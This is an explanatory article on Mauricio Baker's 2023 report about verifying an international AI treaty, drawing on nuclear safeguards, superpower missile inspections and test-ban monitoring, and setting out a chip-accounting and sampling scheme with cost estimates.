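# Mauricio Baker's "Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties" (2023)

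## The report's question and how nuclear treaties are verified

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) is a report by Mauricio Baker, then at Stanford University, on whether states could verify each other's compliance with a treaty on advanced artificial intelligence. Baker draws on nuclear arms control, where governments have more than fifty years of experience with verification. Most of the research was contract work for OpenAI's policy research team, but the report does not necessarily reflect the company's views.

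The report came out in April 2023, within weeks of *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, a technical proposal by Yonadav Shavit of Harvard University. Each author cites the other's work as closely related. Shavit describes how computer chips could record the AI training they perform, how inspectors could compare that record with the developer's own, and how governments could track chips from the factory to prevent secret stockpiling. Baker leaves most of the engineering to Shavit and asks whether states have ever accepted such intrusive checks, and whether the checks worked.

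Baker treats verification as a condition for any enforceable agreement. A state that cannot tell whether its rival is keeping the rules has less to fear from breaking them itself and more reason to break them first. It also has less chance of stopping a rival that cheats. This reasoning assumes that no state wants to be the only one complying. But a check that exposes military or commercial secrets may be unacceptable to every government, so the difficulty is finding methods that are both strict and acceptable. Baker imagines using such methods to enforce, for example, a rule that an independent safety auditor must approve any AI training run with certain high-risk features before it starts.

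Baker considers only AI development that uses very large numbers of specialised chips, because chips are easier to track than algorithms or data. The report covers only one way of checking this development, through mechanisms built into the chips. It does not assess whether a treaty would be a good idea, given its possible economic and military drawbacks. It also leaves out reasons other than verification that talks can fail, such as partisan obstruction, international tension or negotiators who misread each other's red lines.

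Baker draws the nuclear history mainly from a textbook about nonproliferation safeguards, the treaties themselves, and reports by the research group Nuclear Threat Initiative and the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Nuclear arms control is a sensible case to study because it has produced more than a dozen agreements with verification requirements. Baker counts only two major ones in other fields since the Second World War, the Chemical Weapons Convention and the abandoned Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe.

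### Three families of treaty

The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 frightened world leaders into serious negotiation, and Baker sorts the treaties that followed into three families.

Nonproliferation treaties aim to stop new states from getting nuclear weapons. The main one is the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, when five states had the bomb. The treaty let those five keep their weapons, and almost every other state joined and promised never to make any. Three states that never joined and one that left have built nuclear weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verifies compliance with the treaty.

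Arms limitation treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, capped the weapons each country already had. They mostly counted delivery vehicles, the missiles and heavy bombers that carry warheads to their targets. Under these treaties, the two governments inspected each other directly, without an international agency.

Test bans forbid nuclear explosions. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water but allowed them underground. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996 would ban all nuclear explosions but has never entered into force.

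States have since abandoned part of this structure. FIIA's *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* recounts that the United States left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in 2019, and that in 2023 Russia suspended its participation in New START, a treaty on long-range weapons, and pulled back from the CTBT. The methods are still worth knowing in detail because Baker's argument depends on what states once agreed to.

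### Nuclear material: the IAEA's safeguards

The IAEA tracks uranium and plutonium because obtaining them in weapon-usable form is the hardest step in making a bomb. Designing and assembling the device is comparatively simple. Both materials are also rare and radioactive, which makes them unusually easy to track.

Nuclear power uses some of the same materials and equipment as nuclear weapons. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7% of the isotope uranium-235. Plants use centrifuges to raise that share, or enrich the uranium, for reactor fuel, and operators can rearrange the same centrifuges to enrich it to weapon-usable levels. Reactors also produce plutonium as a by-product, and a state can separate it from the spent fuel, a process called reprocessing, and use it in a bomb. The IAEA therefore has to establish that permitted equipment and material stay in peaceful use, rather than just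 look for forbidden equipment. Its measures for doing this are called safeguards.

The basic contract is the Comprehensive Safeguards Agreement, which the NPT requires of states without nuclear weapons. Each state reports every facility that holds nuclear material, except uranium mines, mills and certain waste sites, and hands over the facility's design. Inspectors compare the building with the design, partly to check for hidden rooms. Plant operators keep running accounts of the material in each area, and the state passes these accounts to the IAEA.

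Inspectors then test the accounts. They count items, tip cans to judge their weight, take readings with radiation detectors and send samples to laboratories. Where material is in storage or radiation keeps people out, they put tamper-indicating seals on the containers and leave cameras running. If the seals are intact and the cameras recorded no access, inspectors can rely on the last count. In June 2026, when asked about a return to Iran after the American and Israeli attacks, IAEA head Rafael Grossi said the first goal of any visit would be to check whether the seals on previously inspected material were unbroken and whether any material was missing (Kelly, *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*, 2026).

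How thorough verification must be depends on estimates of how much nuclear material a bomb requires and how quickly a state could turn that material into one. The IAEA's safeguards glossary defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". For plutonium, this is 8 kg. For high enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235), it is an amount containing 25 kg of uranium-235. Baker mentions critics who think a bomb could require between a half and an eighth as much. If they are right, a state could remove enough for a weapon without reaching the amount that inspectors aim to detect.

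The shortest time estimate is seven to ten days, for turning plutonium metal into bomb components, and the longest is three to twelve months, for low enriched uranium. Inspectors therefore typically visit every one, three or twelve months, depending on the material, and add some visits at random times. Baker also records the objection that modern enrichment plants work much faster than the schedule allows for.

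A cheater can take a lot of material from a few containers or a little from many. Inspectors look for large removals by taking quick, rough measurements of many containers. To detect small removals, they use more sensitive instruments, which are too slow to use on every container, so they measure a random sample. Suppose a store holds 1,000 cans and someone has taken a little material from 100 of them. Each randomly chosen can has a one in ten chance of being one of those 100, so the chance that *n* picks all miss is about 0.9 to the power *n*. If the instrument makes no errors, 22 picks give a 90% chance of detecting the theft. Reaching 95% takes about seven more picks, and 99% another fifteen. Because each increase requires more work, the IAEA has to choose a target, and for the most sensitive material it has chosen a detection probability of 90–95%.

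Sampling works only if the accounts and the cans are genuine. According to the IAEA's glossary, a state could undermine it by falsifying records, installing dummy fuel assemblies, borrowing material from another plant for the day of the inspection, or obstructing the inspectors. Inspectors therefore combine several kinds of measurement and sometimes come at short notice. At some plants, operators must also declare certain deliveries on arrival and hold them for a fixed time, so that an inspector who arrives unexpectedly can find them.

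The IAEA's verification operation is large but not enormous. In 2025, the agency carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field, checked more than 24,000 seals and maintained nearly 1,400 cameras, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). Baker puts the agency's verification budget for 2022 at about $150 million.

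When the figures don't match, the IAEA asks the state to explain. It may request documents or measure again, sometimes with part of the plant shut down for a recount. If serious doubts remain, it can report the state to the UN Security Council. In principle, being unable to verify compliance is enough for a report, even without proof that anyone diverted material. In practice, Baker finds, the IAEA seems to report states only when there is fairly clear evidence of a serious violation. The NPT sets no penalties, so other governments decide how to respond.

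### The Additional Protocol and the role of intelligence

The measures described so far apply to places that the state itself has reported. A Comprehensive Safeguards Agreement gives the IAEA little power to look elsewhere. It allows "special inspections", but these are so politically difficult that the IAEA rarely conducts one. In 1997, after Iraq had come close to building a bomb using secret facilities, governments adopted a template for a supplementary agreement, the Additional Protocol.

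A state with an Additional Protocol reports much more, including its uranium mines, centrifuge factories, nuclear research that uses no nuclear material, and the other buildings on nuclear sites. Inspectors can visit these places with 24 hours' notice. They can also ask to take environmental samples anywhere else in the country, for instance by wiping a surface with a cloth and testing the cloth for stray particles of uranium or plutonium. Baker calls this a challenge inspection, a term from the Chemical Weapons Convention for an inspection of a suspected site, whether or not it has been declared. A state may reply that it cannot provide access, but it must then make "every reasonable effort" to satisfy the IAEA in some other way.

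Adopting the Additional Protocol is voluntary. The IAEA reported that 138 states had both a Comprehensive Safeguards Agreement and an Additional Protocol in force by June 2025. According to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*, 47 states had only the Comprehensive Safeguards Agreement at the end of 2024.

The right to visit suspected sites is of little use to inspectors unless they have a reason to suspect a particular site. The IAEA buys satellite images and reads open sources, but Baker finds no sign that it has a comprehensive process of its own for discovering hidden plants. It depends on tips from national intelligence agencies, which have spies, intercepted communications, sharper satellite images and long experience monitoring the trade in nuclear equipment. No treaty obliges these agencies to share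 what they know, and they share it informally and unevenly.

Baker suggests that IAEA inspections are useful even when a spy agency already knows about a site, because the inspectors' findings are more credible. Other governments can dismiss an accusation from one country's secret service, which has its own interests and will not reveal its methods, more easily than a finding by international inspectors who visited the site and took samples. On this account, intelligence tips and the right of access are much more useful together than separately.

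### Missiles and bombers: the American and Soviet treaties

The SALT I accords of 1972, the earliest agreements between the two superpowers, provided for no inspections, because the Soviet side feared espionage. Each country monitored the other with its own satellites, radar and other remote tools, which diplomats call national technical means. Three later treaties provided for inspections. The INF Treaty of 1987 banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km, while START I (1991) and New START (2010) cut the number of long-range weapons.

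Under these three, each side gave the other a list of its delivery vehicles, with their types, dimensions and locations, and kept it up to date. Such a list is useful even if it is false, because the details make it easier to disprove. If Russia had reported only a national total of long-range missiles, an American official would have needed to know about most of its bases to prove the total wrong. Once Russia reported a number for each base, a visit to a single base could show that its number was false.

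The treaties allowed each side between 10 and 28 inspections a year, depending on the treaty. Inspectors did simple work, counting missiles and measuring them, sometimes with tape measures. In some cases they also read serial numbers, which made it harder to swap one missile for another. Escorts from the host country stayed with them throughout and checked their equipment.

Warheads were harder to count, because one missile can carry several and their design is among a state's most closely guarded secrets. Under New START, the host opened the front end of the missile and draped a soft cover over the objects inside, so that inspectors could count them without learning their technical characteristics.

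The two countries also monitored the gates of a total of three missile assembly plants around the clock. About 30 foreign monitors lived near each plant but could not go in. A fence with sensors or cameras ensured that anything big enough to hold a banned missile left through a few designated exits, where the monitors measured it or, if necessary, X-rayed it. Glaser explains in *Nuclear Arms Control and Verification* (2024) that monitors at Votkinsk in Russia used the X-ray machine to confirm that the plant was producing only a permitted type of single-warhead missile. According to Glaser, there were about 850 on-site inspections under the INF Treaty. New START dropped plant monitoring, reportedly because it was expensive and not very useful.

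The inspectors went only to declared sites, so finding a secret missile base depended on satellites and, presumably, spies. The treaties made this easier by forbidding each side to jam the other's satellites or cover mobile missiles with nets. They also required each side to display some weapons, for example by opening a roof while a satellite could see in. Radar tracked missile test flights, and the two sides exchanged flight data.

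### Nuclear tests: listening from a distance

A nuclear explosion is hard to hide because its effects can be detected from far away. The organisation that the CTBT set up has been building the International Monitoring System, a planned worldwide network of about 300 stations. Seismic stations record waves in the ground, hydroacoustic stations record sound in the oceans, and infrasound stations record very low-frequency sound in the air. Radionuclide stations collect radioactive particles that an explosion releases.

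Analysts also have to work out where the explosion took place, or they cannot hold anyone responsible. For the three kinds of wave, they compare arrival times at different stations, as seismologists do to locate an earthquake. Particles give a rougher location, which analysts estimate by running a model of the world's winds backwards in time from the station that detected them. A data centre shares the raw recordings and the analysis with member states, many of which have their own sensors. Baker estimates that the organisation allotted about $100 million to verification in 2020.

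The sensor network operates even though the treaty is not in force, because states can agree to host sensors without it, and the United States and others have helped pay for the network. On-site inspections, however, cannot be required under the CTBT until it takes effect, which requires ratification by 44 named countries. Eight of them had not ratified it when Baker was writing. Once the treaty is in force, inspectors could visit the site of a suspicious event located by the sensors if at least 30 of the 51 members of an executive council agreed. They could search for radioactive material, underground cavities and aftershocks, and drill for samples.

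### What states declare and what they hide

These systems check what a state has declared and search for what it has not, and the two tasks require different tools. The IAEA refers to them as verifying the "correctness" and "completeness" of a declaration. Its inspectors can confirm that all the material at a declared plant matches the records and still not know about an undeclared plant. In the superpower treaties, inspectors checked declarations, while satellites were used to search for undeclared activity. A complete test ban leaves nothing to declare, so verifying it consists entirely of searching for tests.

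The IAEA's annual results show the gap between the two. Of the 137 states that had both agreements in force in 2024, the agency concluded for 75 that all their nuclear material remained in peaceful use, according to Energy Jobline's *IAEA Applied Safeguards for 190 States* (2025). For 61 others, it reached that conclusion only for declared material, because it was still evaluating whether they had anything undeclared.

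When the IAEA checks declared nuclear material, it can aim for a 90–95% chance of noticing a theft and calculate how many containers it must open to reach that. But Baker points out that the odds of finding a hidden plant are hard to quantify, because they can depend heavily on espionage, which is secret and follows no fixed routine.

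## What the nuclear record shows and the argument Baker draws from it

Nobody can calculate the odds of finding a secret plant, so the best evidence is how often verification has caught real cheaters. Baker reviewed the known cases up to early 2023 and found that the strongest widely used system in each family of treaties had no known major failure. For nonproliferation, that system is a Comprehensive Safeguards Agreement combined with an Additional Protocol. For missiles and bombers, it is the mix of inspections and satellite monitoring under the INF Treaty, START I and New START. For test bans, it is the International Monitoring System. Weaker systems missed several serious violations, and few states are known to have tried to cheat the strong ones.

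### The cases up to 2023

Baker cites a count of seven states that pursued nuclear weapons after promising under the NPT not to: Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, South Korea, Syria and Yugoslavia. Only North Korea acquired a bomb, several years after it announced its withdrawal from the treaty. None of the seven removed a significant quantity of nuclear material from a plant under safeguards. Iraq planned to after the international backlash to its invasion of Kuwait, but cancelled the plan when American-led bombing happened to destroy other equipment the plan required.

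The serious cheating happened where inspectors were not looking. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria built secret facilities that the safeguards did not reveal while they had only Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements. The IAEA also missed weapons research in Yugoslavia and suspicious foreign purchases by South Korea. It eventually concluded that a building in Syria had "very likely" been a nuclear reactor, but only several years after Israel bombed it.

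Safeguards worked better in North Korea, where the first inspections showed that the country had processed more plutonium than it admitted. Diplomats then failed to stop the programme, and North Korea built nuclear weapons.

The strong systems have a much shorter record. Iran is the only state known to have pursued a weapons programme while applying an Additional Protocol, though it denies this. Inspectors took samples at three suspected sites, at least some of them reported by other governments, and found particles of processed uranium that Iran struggled to explain. Baker counts this as a success for the Additional Protocol, but notes that it was unclear how long the activity had gone unnoticed.

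Under the three missile treaties with inspections, there has been one allegation of serious secret cheating. Twenty-six years after the INF Treaty took effect, the United States accused Russia of developing and flight-testing a banned missile. The accusation came about five years after Russia began developing the missile, which seems slow. Baker tentatively judges the American monitoring adequate, because the missile may not have been recognisable as a violation until late in its testing, which continued for another two years. Five years after the accusation, Russia had reportedly deployed fewer than 100 of the missiles, less than a fifteenth of what the Soviet Union had before the treaty.

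The International Monitoring System detected all six of North Korea's known nuclear tests. These detections are weak evidence about whether the network would catch a small explosion that a state was trying to hide, because North Korea announced the tests itself and had not signed the CTBT. Baker found no clear violation of a test ban up to 2023. The main possible exception is the Vela incident, a suspected test in 1979, before the network existed. The evidence on it is still mixed.

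Iran and Russia are therefore the only known cases of serious cheating against the strongest systems. A system that caught only half of all cheaters would have a one in four chance of catching both. The scarcity of cases may be a good sign. Baker treats the absence of any known attempt to exceed the missile limits by a wide margin as some evidence that both sides thought they would be caught. That reasoning is less convincing for the Additional Protocol, since adopting it is voluntary and a state that plans to build a secret plant has a reason not to adopt it.

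Some violations may also have gone undiscovered. Baker expects few, because a state that wants nuclear weapons for deterrence or prestige has reason to let others know, and because a change of leadership can bring old programmes to light. But two of the ten states widely thought to have acquired nuclear weapons, Israel and South Africa, were slow to announce it.

### What has happened since

The biggest setbacks since 2023 have been political and public. The INF Treaty had already collapsed in a similar way in 2019, even though monitoring had detected a violation. In *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*, a report written partly by former nuclear negotiators, Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues (2026) blame the collapse partly on the two governments' failure to make full use of the commission that existed to settle compliance disputes. Once an accusation is public, they argue, each side's position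 hardens.

New START ended without a comparable accusation of secret cheating. The two countries stopped inspections during the pandemic, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), the United States did not try to negotiate a successor and turned down a Russian offer to keep observing the main limits in the meantime. The American, Russian and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a "dialogue on reducing nuclear risks", but no arms control negotiations had begun.

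This continues a longer decline. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues counted 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s, and two in the 2010s, one of which was New START.

In Iran, the IAEA has had no access to the bombed nuclear sites since the Israeli and American attacks of June 2025. Nuclear sites were attacked again in the war that began in February 2026, and in October IAEA head Rafael Grossi asked the UN Security Council for immediate access, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). Grossi had discussed a return of inspectors in June, but it had still not happened by 19 November, when Murphy reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) that the only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr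 power plant. Iran has not said what happened to its highly enriched uranium, some of it close to weapons grade.

One Iranian enrichment plant has never been inspected. Iran declared it on 12 June 2025, and the IAEA planned to visit on 13 June, but the bombing began that day. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes a confidential report in which the agency admits that it does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material.

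This differs from the earlier failure in Iraq, because the inspectors know what they have lost sight of and have told their member states. Still, nobody outside Iran can say where the material is. Seals and cameras are useful only if inspectors can return to check them, so a long loss of access becomes a loss of detection. The track record Baker describes covers how well verification works while states allow it. It doesn't show how long they will keep allowing it, and events since 2023 are not reassuring on that point.

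### Iraq, and what negotiators had to balance

The worst failure in the record happened because Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements were never meant to detect secret plants. Experts have suggested several reasons why negotiators around 1970 accepted this. The negotiators may have expected intelligence agencies to find such plants and report them, or thought that most countries could not build a complete fuel cycle alone. They also seem to have believed that states would never accept wide-ranging searches and that the IAEA had no good search methods. Baker warns that the experts cite little evidence for these explanations.

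Iraq's secret nuclear programme showed that the gap was dangerous. It operated in buildings next to ones that the IAEA was inspecting, and it came to light only because Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. Grossi later said that "what Chernobyl was to safety, Iraq was to safeguards". After the discovery, the IAEA reviewed its existing agreements and began to use powers it already had, such as taking environmental samples and demanding building designs earlier. It gained wider access only with the Additional Protocol.

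Baker concludes that the original negotiators relied on fragile assumptions and left too little room for later changes. But they also faced many pressures. Governments feared industrial espionage, and Japan pressed for especially strict confidentiality rules. Countries that produced uranium and thorium opposed safeguards on mining. States without nuclear weapons worried that inspections would put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage. The nuclear powers reportedly won them over by offering to place their own commercial plants under safeguards.

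START I allowed either superpower to suspend almost all verification while it dispersed its nuclear forces in a crisis. The American armed services complained that inspections interrupted their work, so New START had fewer types of inspection. Some provisions had little to do with verification. Rose Gottemoeller, New START's chief American negotiator, recalled that the treaty did not need exchanges of missile flight data but that some senators were determined to have them. In other talks, states objected that proposals would infringe their sovereignty, conflict with their constitutions or require new laws.

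Mayhew and colleagues describe the central difficulty as a conflict between intrusiveness and secrecy. An up-to-date list of missile locations helps inspectors but also helps an enemy choose targets. They see a similar conflict between thoroughness and cost, which they say was the main reason the two countries replaced START I instead of extending it.

### The argument for "qualified optimism"

Baker asks whether verifying an AI treaty through mechanisms built into the chips, such as a tamper-evident activity log, would be harder than nuclear verification. Inspectors would first have to check that the mechanisms were present and intact.

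A challenge counts as "manageable" in the report if some nuclear verification system faced a similar or greater difficulty, states adopted the system anyway, and it worked. Of the pressures on nuclear negotiators, Baker identifies three as likely to matter most for AI: secrecy and security, cost, and the lack of legal and cultural precedent. The others look easier to deal with. For instance, participating countries could protect their industries through joint export controls, and inspectors could respect privacy by visiting data centres but not homes.

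Secrecy is the hardest of the three. Governments might have to reveal where their data centres are, let inspectors near the chips, and accept chip features that a spy or saboteur might exploit. The nuclear precedent for disclosing locations is strong. Nearly all states have told the IAEA where their nuclear energy facilities are, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their missile bases were.

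Inspecting the chips is harder, because they process private data and valuable software. Baker argues that engineers would first have to develop inspection methods that do not expose this information. Some officials would still be nervous about having foreigners or their equipment in the building. But states have already allowed inspectors and cameras near secret centrifuge designs, and Russian and American inspectors have counted the covered warheads on each other's missiles.

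Baker's rough estimates suggest that inspections limited to large-scale AI development in data centres would cost about as much as nuclear safeguards, or less.

The lack of precedent matters because officials and legislatures may refuse a form of inspection that nobody has tried. States got used to nuclear inspections gradually. The first IAEA safeguards covered only research and experimental reactors. During the 1960s they grew to cover every declared nuclear facility in a state, and in the 1990s many states also accepted searches for undeclared ones. According to an IAEA history, governments would once have regarded unannounced inspections as an unacceptable breach of sovereignty. The superpowers at first relied on satellites alone, then allowed inspections of intermediate-range missiles and later of long-range ones.

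The IAEA could adopt some improvements, such as new inspection technology, by majority vote, but changes that each country had to ratify took years longer, and many countries still have not accepted them. Recent experience also supports starting with a modest agreement that the parties can extend later. Mayhew and colleagues ran a workshop in which 25 diplomats, military experts and policymakers practised negotiating warhead verification, and most came to prefer this approach.

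Baker concludes from this record that two preparations are needed. One is to develop ways of checking AI hardware that protect private information, create no serious security risks and come at an acceptable price. The other is to set up an early, incomplete verification system with flexible legal powers, so that governments can close its gaps quickly when they have the political will. With both in place, the main foreseeable problems would mostly be ones that states have solved before. Baker calls these preparations "tall orders" and the resulting outlook "qualified optimism".

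### How well the conclusion follows

Baker matches each challenge to a separate nuclear precedent, and the precedents come from different systems. The superpowers admitted their rivals' inspectors to military bases, but those inspectors mostly counted and measured things. States without nuclear weapons let an international agency make much deeper checks, but on civilian industries. Mayhew and colleagues point out that confidentiality in IAEA safeguards mainly protects commercial know-how, and that states have been more guarded about access when military secrets are involved. An advanced AI data centre could hold both kinds of secret, and the inspectors might answer to the country's main rival. Baker does not identify a nuclear system that had to deal with all of this at once, but does acknowledge that the number of inspections, and the amount of sensitive information inspectors would need,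 might differ for AI.

The hardware checks are a bigger problem, because they do not exist yet and there is little in nuclear history to help build them. The closest parallel is attempts to verify warheads directly. A radiation detector can confirm that an object contains weapons plutonium, but the same readings might reveal how the weapon is designed. Researchers have therefore developed "information barriers", which process the readings and show the inspector only whether the object passes. The owner must be sure that the device leaks nothing else, and the inspector must be sure that nobody has rigged it. The range of acceptable readings is also hard to set, because a pass gives away design details if the range is too narrow, and a decoy can pass if it is too wide.

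The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked from 1996 to 2002 on a system that would let inspectors confirm one fact about a warhead without learning the rest, but the project ended without settling whether the equipment could be trusted. Mayhew and colleagues report that, after decades of research, no treaty has ever used such a system. The missile treaties avoided the problem because inspectors did not have to examine the warheads directly. An inspector under an AI treaty would similarly have to confirm one fact about a training run without learning the rest.

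Baker anticipates the objection that a political history overlooks technical problems, and replies that this is why developing the hardware checks is one of the two preparations. Baker also acknowledges that nuclear arms control has no obvious equivalent to checking software or computer hardware. The reply is fair, but it means the optimism depends on solving what may be the hardest part of the problem. The nuclear record supports the narrower claim that governments might well accept such checks if engineers could make them work.

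"Manageable" is also a generous standard, since it requires only one success. Disputes over verification have often weakened agreements or prevented them. Mayhew and colleagues recount that the 1963 test ban left out underground tests after the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on how many on-site inspections a complete ban would need. Wan and colleagues note that major powers blocked a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention in 2001. A difficulty that states overcame once, in favourable conditions, could still cause an AI treaty to fail.

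Those conditions included governments that badly wanted an agreement. In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues scored the verification in 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100, using features such as the depth of access and whether inspections were automatic. START I, New START and the INF Treaty scored highest, between 53 and 59. The researchers credit this largely to both superpowers having the same incentive and ability to demand strict checks, and they found weaker verification in multilateral treaties even when the weapons were equally dangerous. They chose the weights themselves, so the exact scores mean little, but the pattern suggests that a treaty between two well-matched rivals has better prospects than a global one.

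Baker notes that governments currently give AI security a fairly low priority, and that some AI risks are more speculative than the nuclear danger, which negotiators had seen clearly demonstrated. Baker does not claim that the political will for an AI treaty exists, but argues for preparing early because this could change suddenly, as it did after Iraq. The CTBT's sensor network, which works even though the treaty is not in force, shows how much can be ready in advance.

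## How AI chips could be counted and inspected

In an appendix, Baker describes how inspectors could find AI chips and check that their built-in mechanisms are intact, mainly using methods that states have already accepted for nuclear material and missiles. Baker uses the scheme to show that chip accounting is possible but does not recommend it as policy, because a method with a good political precedent may not be the best one available.

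Under the paper's hypothetical treaty, states would tell an international organisation the location and specifications of every cutting-edge AI chip and every machine that makes such chips, and would keep this information up to date. Each chip would carry a unique identifier, such as a serial number, and any other design features the treaty required. States could keep data-centre chips only in factories, data centres, storage sites and destruction plants, or in transit between them for a limited time. A large number of these chips anywhere else would be a violation, so inspectors would not have to show what the owner was using them for.

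The scheme is meant to catch large violations, either many chips at undeclared places or many declared chips that lack the required features. Baker does not specify exactly which chips the treaty would cover.

### From factory to destruction

A chip factory could cheat by making more chips than it reports. Inspectors would fit instruments that measure output to the machines or their power supply, as the IAEA does with automatic counters in nuclear plants. They would look for undeclared purchases of materials and monitor the gates for undeclared shipments, as the superpowers did at missile plants. The factory might also hide extra machines, so inspectors would search for them and compare the building with its declared design, as the IAEA does.

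Monitoring the gates of chip factories would probably be harder than it was for missile plants. Monitors at missile plants could ignore anything too small to hold a banned missile, whereas thousands of chips would fit in an ordinary lorry. But there are few chip factories to watch. A single company in Taiwan makes almost all advanced AI chips, according to the research group Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. This concentration keeps the cost of monitoring down, but it also means the United States and China could not monitor the most important stage of production just by inspecting each other.

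When chips leave the factory, cameras and GPS devices would follow them to their destination. Inspections there would show whether they had arrived.

At data centres and storage sites, inspectors would pick random identifiers from the declared list and ask the operator to produce those chips. This combines the IAEA's random sampling with the serial numbers used in the missile treaties. An operator with missing chips might say the requested chips had just been shipped out. To prevent this, sites would have to hold every chip for a minimum period after delivery, a rule adapted from one the IAEA applies to some nuclear deliveries.

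Inspectors would also look for unlisted chips. They would count the chips in the server rooms, check some of the identifiers, and search the other rooms with equipment that can detect chips. Some would stand at the exits, as American and Soviet inspectors did at missile bases, so that staff could not move chips out of a room before the search reached it. Cameras would monitor the site between visits. During the same visits, inspectors could examine a random sample of chips for tampering, roughly as the IAEA does with its seals.

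When chips wear out, an owner might claim to have melted them down but secretly keep them. Inspectors could watch the destruction in person or by camera, and the missile treaties also had set procedures for eliminating weapons. As an alternative, Baker suggests making owners store old chips under monitoring until they are obsolete. This option isn't available to nuclear inspectors because plutonium does not become obsolete.

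### Looking for undeclared sites

A state could also build a secret data centre or even a chip factory. Governments would look for these by using satellites and monitoring sales of the equipment such sites need. Inspectors could interview people in the industry and collect tips from informants. Challenge inspections would then settle suspicions about particular sites.

Large AI data centres are easy to spot. Epoch AI, a private group with no right to enter them, tracks them in its *AI data centers* database using satellite images and building permits. By September 2026, the database covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power. But Epoch AI also relies on news reports and company announcements to discover sites, so a data centre that a government kept secret would be harder to find this way.

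Baker counts at least five layers of defence against chips at undeclared sites. There are at least two ways to detect each method of getting chips there and at least two ways to detect each method of storing and using them, and human sources provide another layer. Inspections, cameras and human sources form three layers of defence against tampering with declared chips.

The value of this count depends on how independent the layers are. Five layers that each caught half of all attempts would together catch about 97% if they worked independently, but only half if they all failed in the same cases. Several of these layers could fail together. If a factory under-reported its output, for example, the extra chips would never appear on the list, so no inspector at a data centre would ask to see them and no camera would follow them in transit.

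A secret factory that supplied a secret data centre would escape even more of the system. Only national intelligence agencies, using satellites, trade monitoring and informants, and any challenge inspections they prompted could still expose the scheme. The agencies would have two chances to detect it, since the factory and the data centre need different equipment, but this is much less protection than five independent layers. However, a secret factory for cutting-edge chips would be extremely hard to build, so under-reporting by a declared factory seems the more realistic danger.

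Baker rates one combination of layers as able to reach a detection probability of at least 90%, without claiming that every layer is strong. The combination consists of the output instruments, the searches for hidden machines, the sampling of declared chips and the waiting period before destruction. Most of it depends on monitoring factories, so it would not account for chips made before the treaty.

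### How many chips inspectors would have to check

Baker estimates the number of checks with the same reasoning that applies to sampling cans of nuclear material:

*n* = *F* × ln(1 − *p*) / ln(1 − *M*/*N*)

Here *n* is the number of chips inspectors check in a year, *N* is the total number they sample from, and *M* is the number of missing or altered chips that would amount to a serious violation. The desired detection probability is *p*, *F* is the number of rounds of checks in a year, and ln is the natural logarithm.

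To derive the formula, suppose that *M* of the *N* declared chips are missing. As with the cans, the chance that *k* independent picks all find a chip in its place is (1 − *M*/*N*) to the power *k*. Inspectors want this chance of overlooking the violation to be at most 1 − *p*. Setting the two equal and taking logarithms gives *k* = ln(1 − *p*) / ln(1 − *M*/*N*), the number of checks in one round. Multiplying by *F* gives the total for the year. The answer is slightly too high because the derivation allows inspectors to pick the same chip twice.

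If a country declares 1,000,000 chips and 10,000 of them are missing, inspectors who do one round a year need about 230 checks for a 90% chance of asking for at least one missing chip. If only 1,000 are missing, they need about 2,300. As long as *M* is a small fraction of *N*, the number of checks needed for a 90% chance is about 2.3 × *F* × *N*/*M*. It therefore grows in proportion to the number of chips in the country and shrinks in proportion to the number missing.

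A cheater might try to use fewer chips for longer. Shavit calculates that this improves the chance of escaping detection by less than 5%, because each chip goes through more rounds of checks during the violation.

As with nuclear material, sampling cannot reveal what a state never declared. If a state truthfully declares a million chips and hides another 100,000, *M* is zero, and inspectors could check every chip on the list without finding anything wrong. They can discover the hidden chips only by checking factory output or finding where the state keeps them.

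Chips made before the treaty are the hardest to account for, because nobody was monitoring the factories. Shavit warned in 2023 that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the necessary security features, and that governments might be unable to find some of them. Companies have since sold far more. Inspectors could compare the first declarations with manufacturers' sales records, but chips that had changed hands after the original sale would be hard to trace.

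### What the inspections would cost

Baker concludes from three rough comparisons with the IAEA that inspections would cost about as much as nuclear safeguards, or less. "About as much" here means less than ten times as much.

The IAEA carried out about 2,900 nuclear inspections a year in 2019 and 2020. Estimates at the time of Baker's report put the number of large data centres at between 100 and 1,000, with cutting-edge AI chips in only some of them. The leading chip manufacturers each reported fewer than 20 modern factories. Inspectors could therefore visit every relevant site several times a year without exceeding the IAEA's total. If the number of data centres grew, governments could limit how many they authorised.

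Baker next compares the number of items that inspectors would check. He guesses that the IAEA examines about 140,000 items a year during its inventories, assuming 250 at each of 560 facilities, in addition to about 25,000 seals. For AI, he assumes that a serious violation would require 10,000 to 100,000 chips for a year, out of a deliberately exaggerated world total of 2.5 billion. A 90% chance of detection would then require 58,000 to 580,000 checks a year, or about 0.4 to 4 times the IAEA's inventory figure. Baker argues that if the number of chips grew even further, the world economy would have to grow too, so the burden relative to the economy would not rise much.

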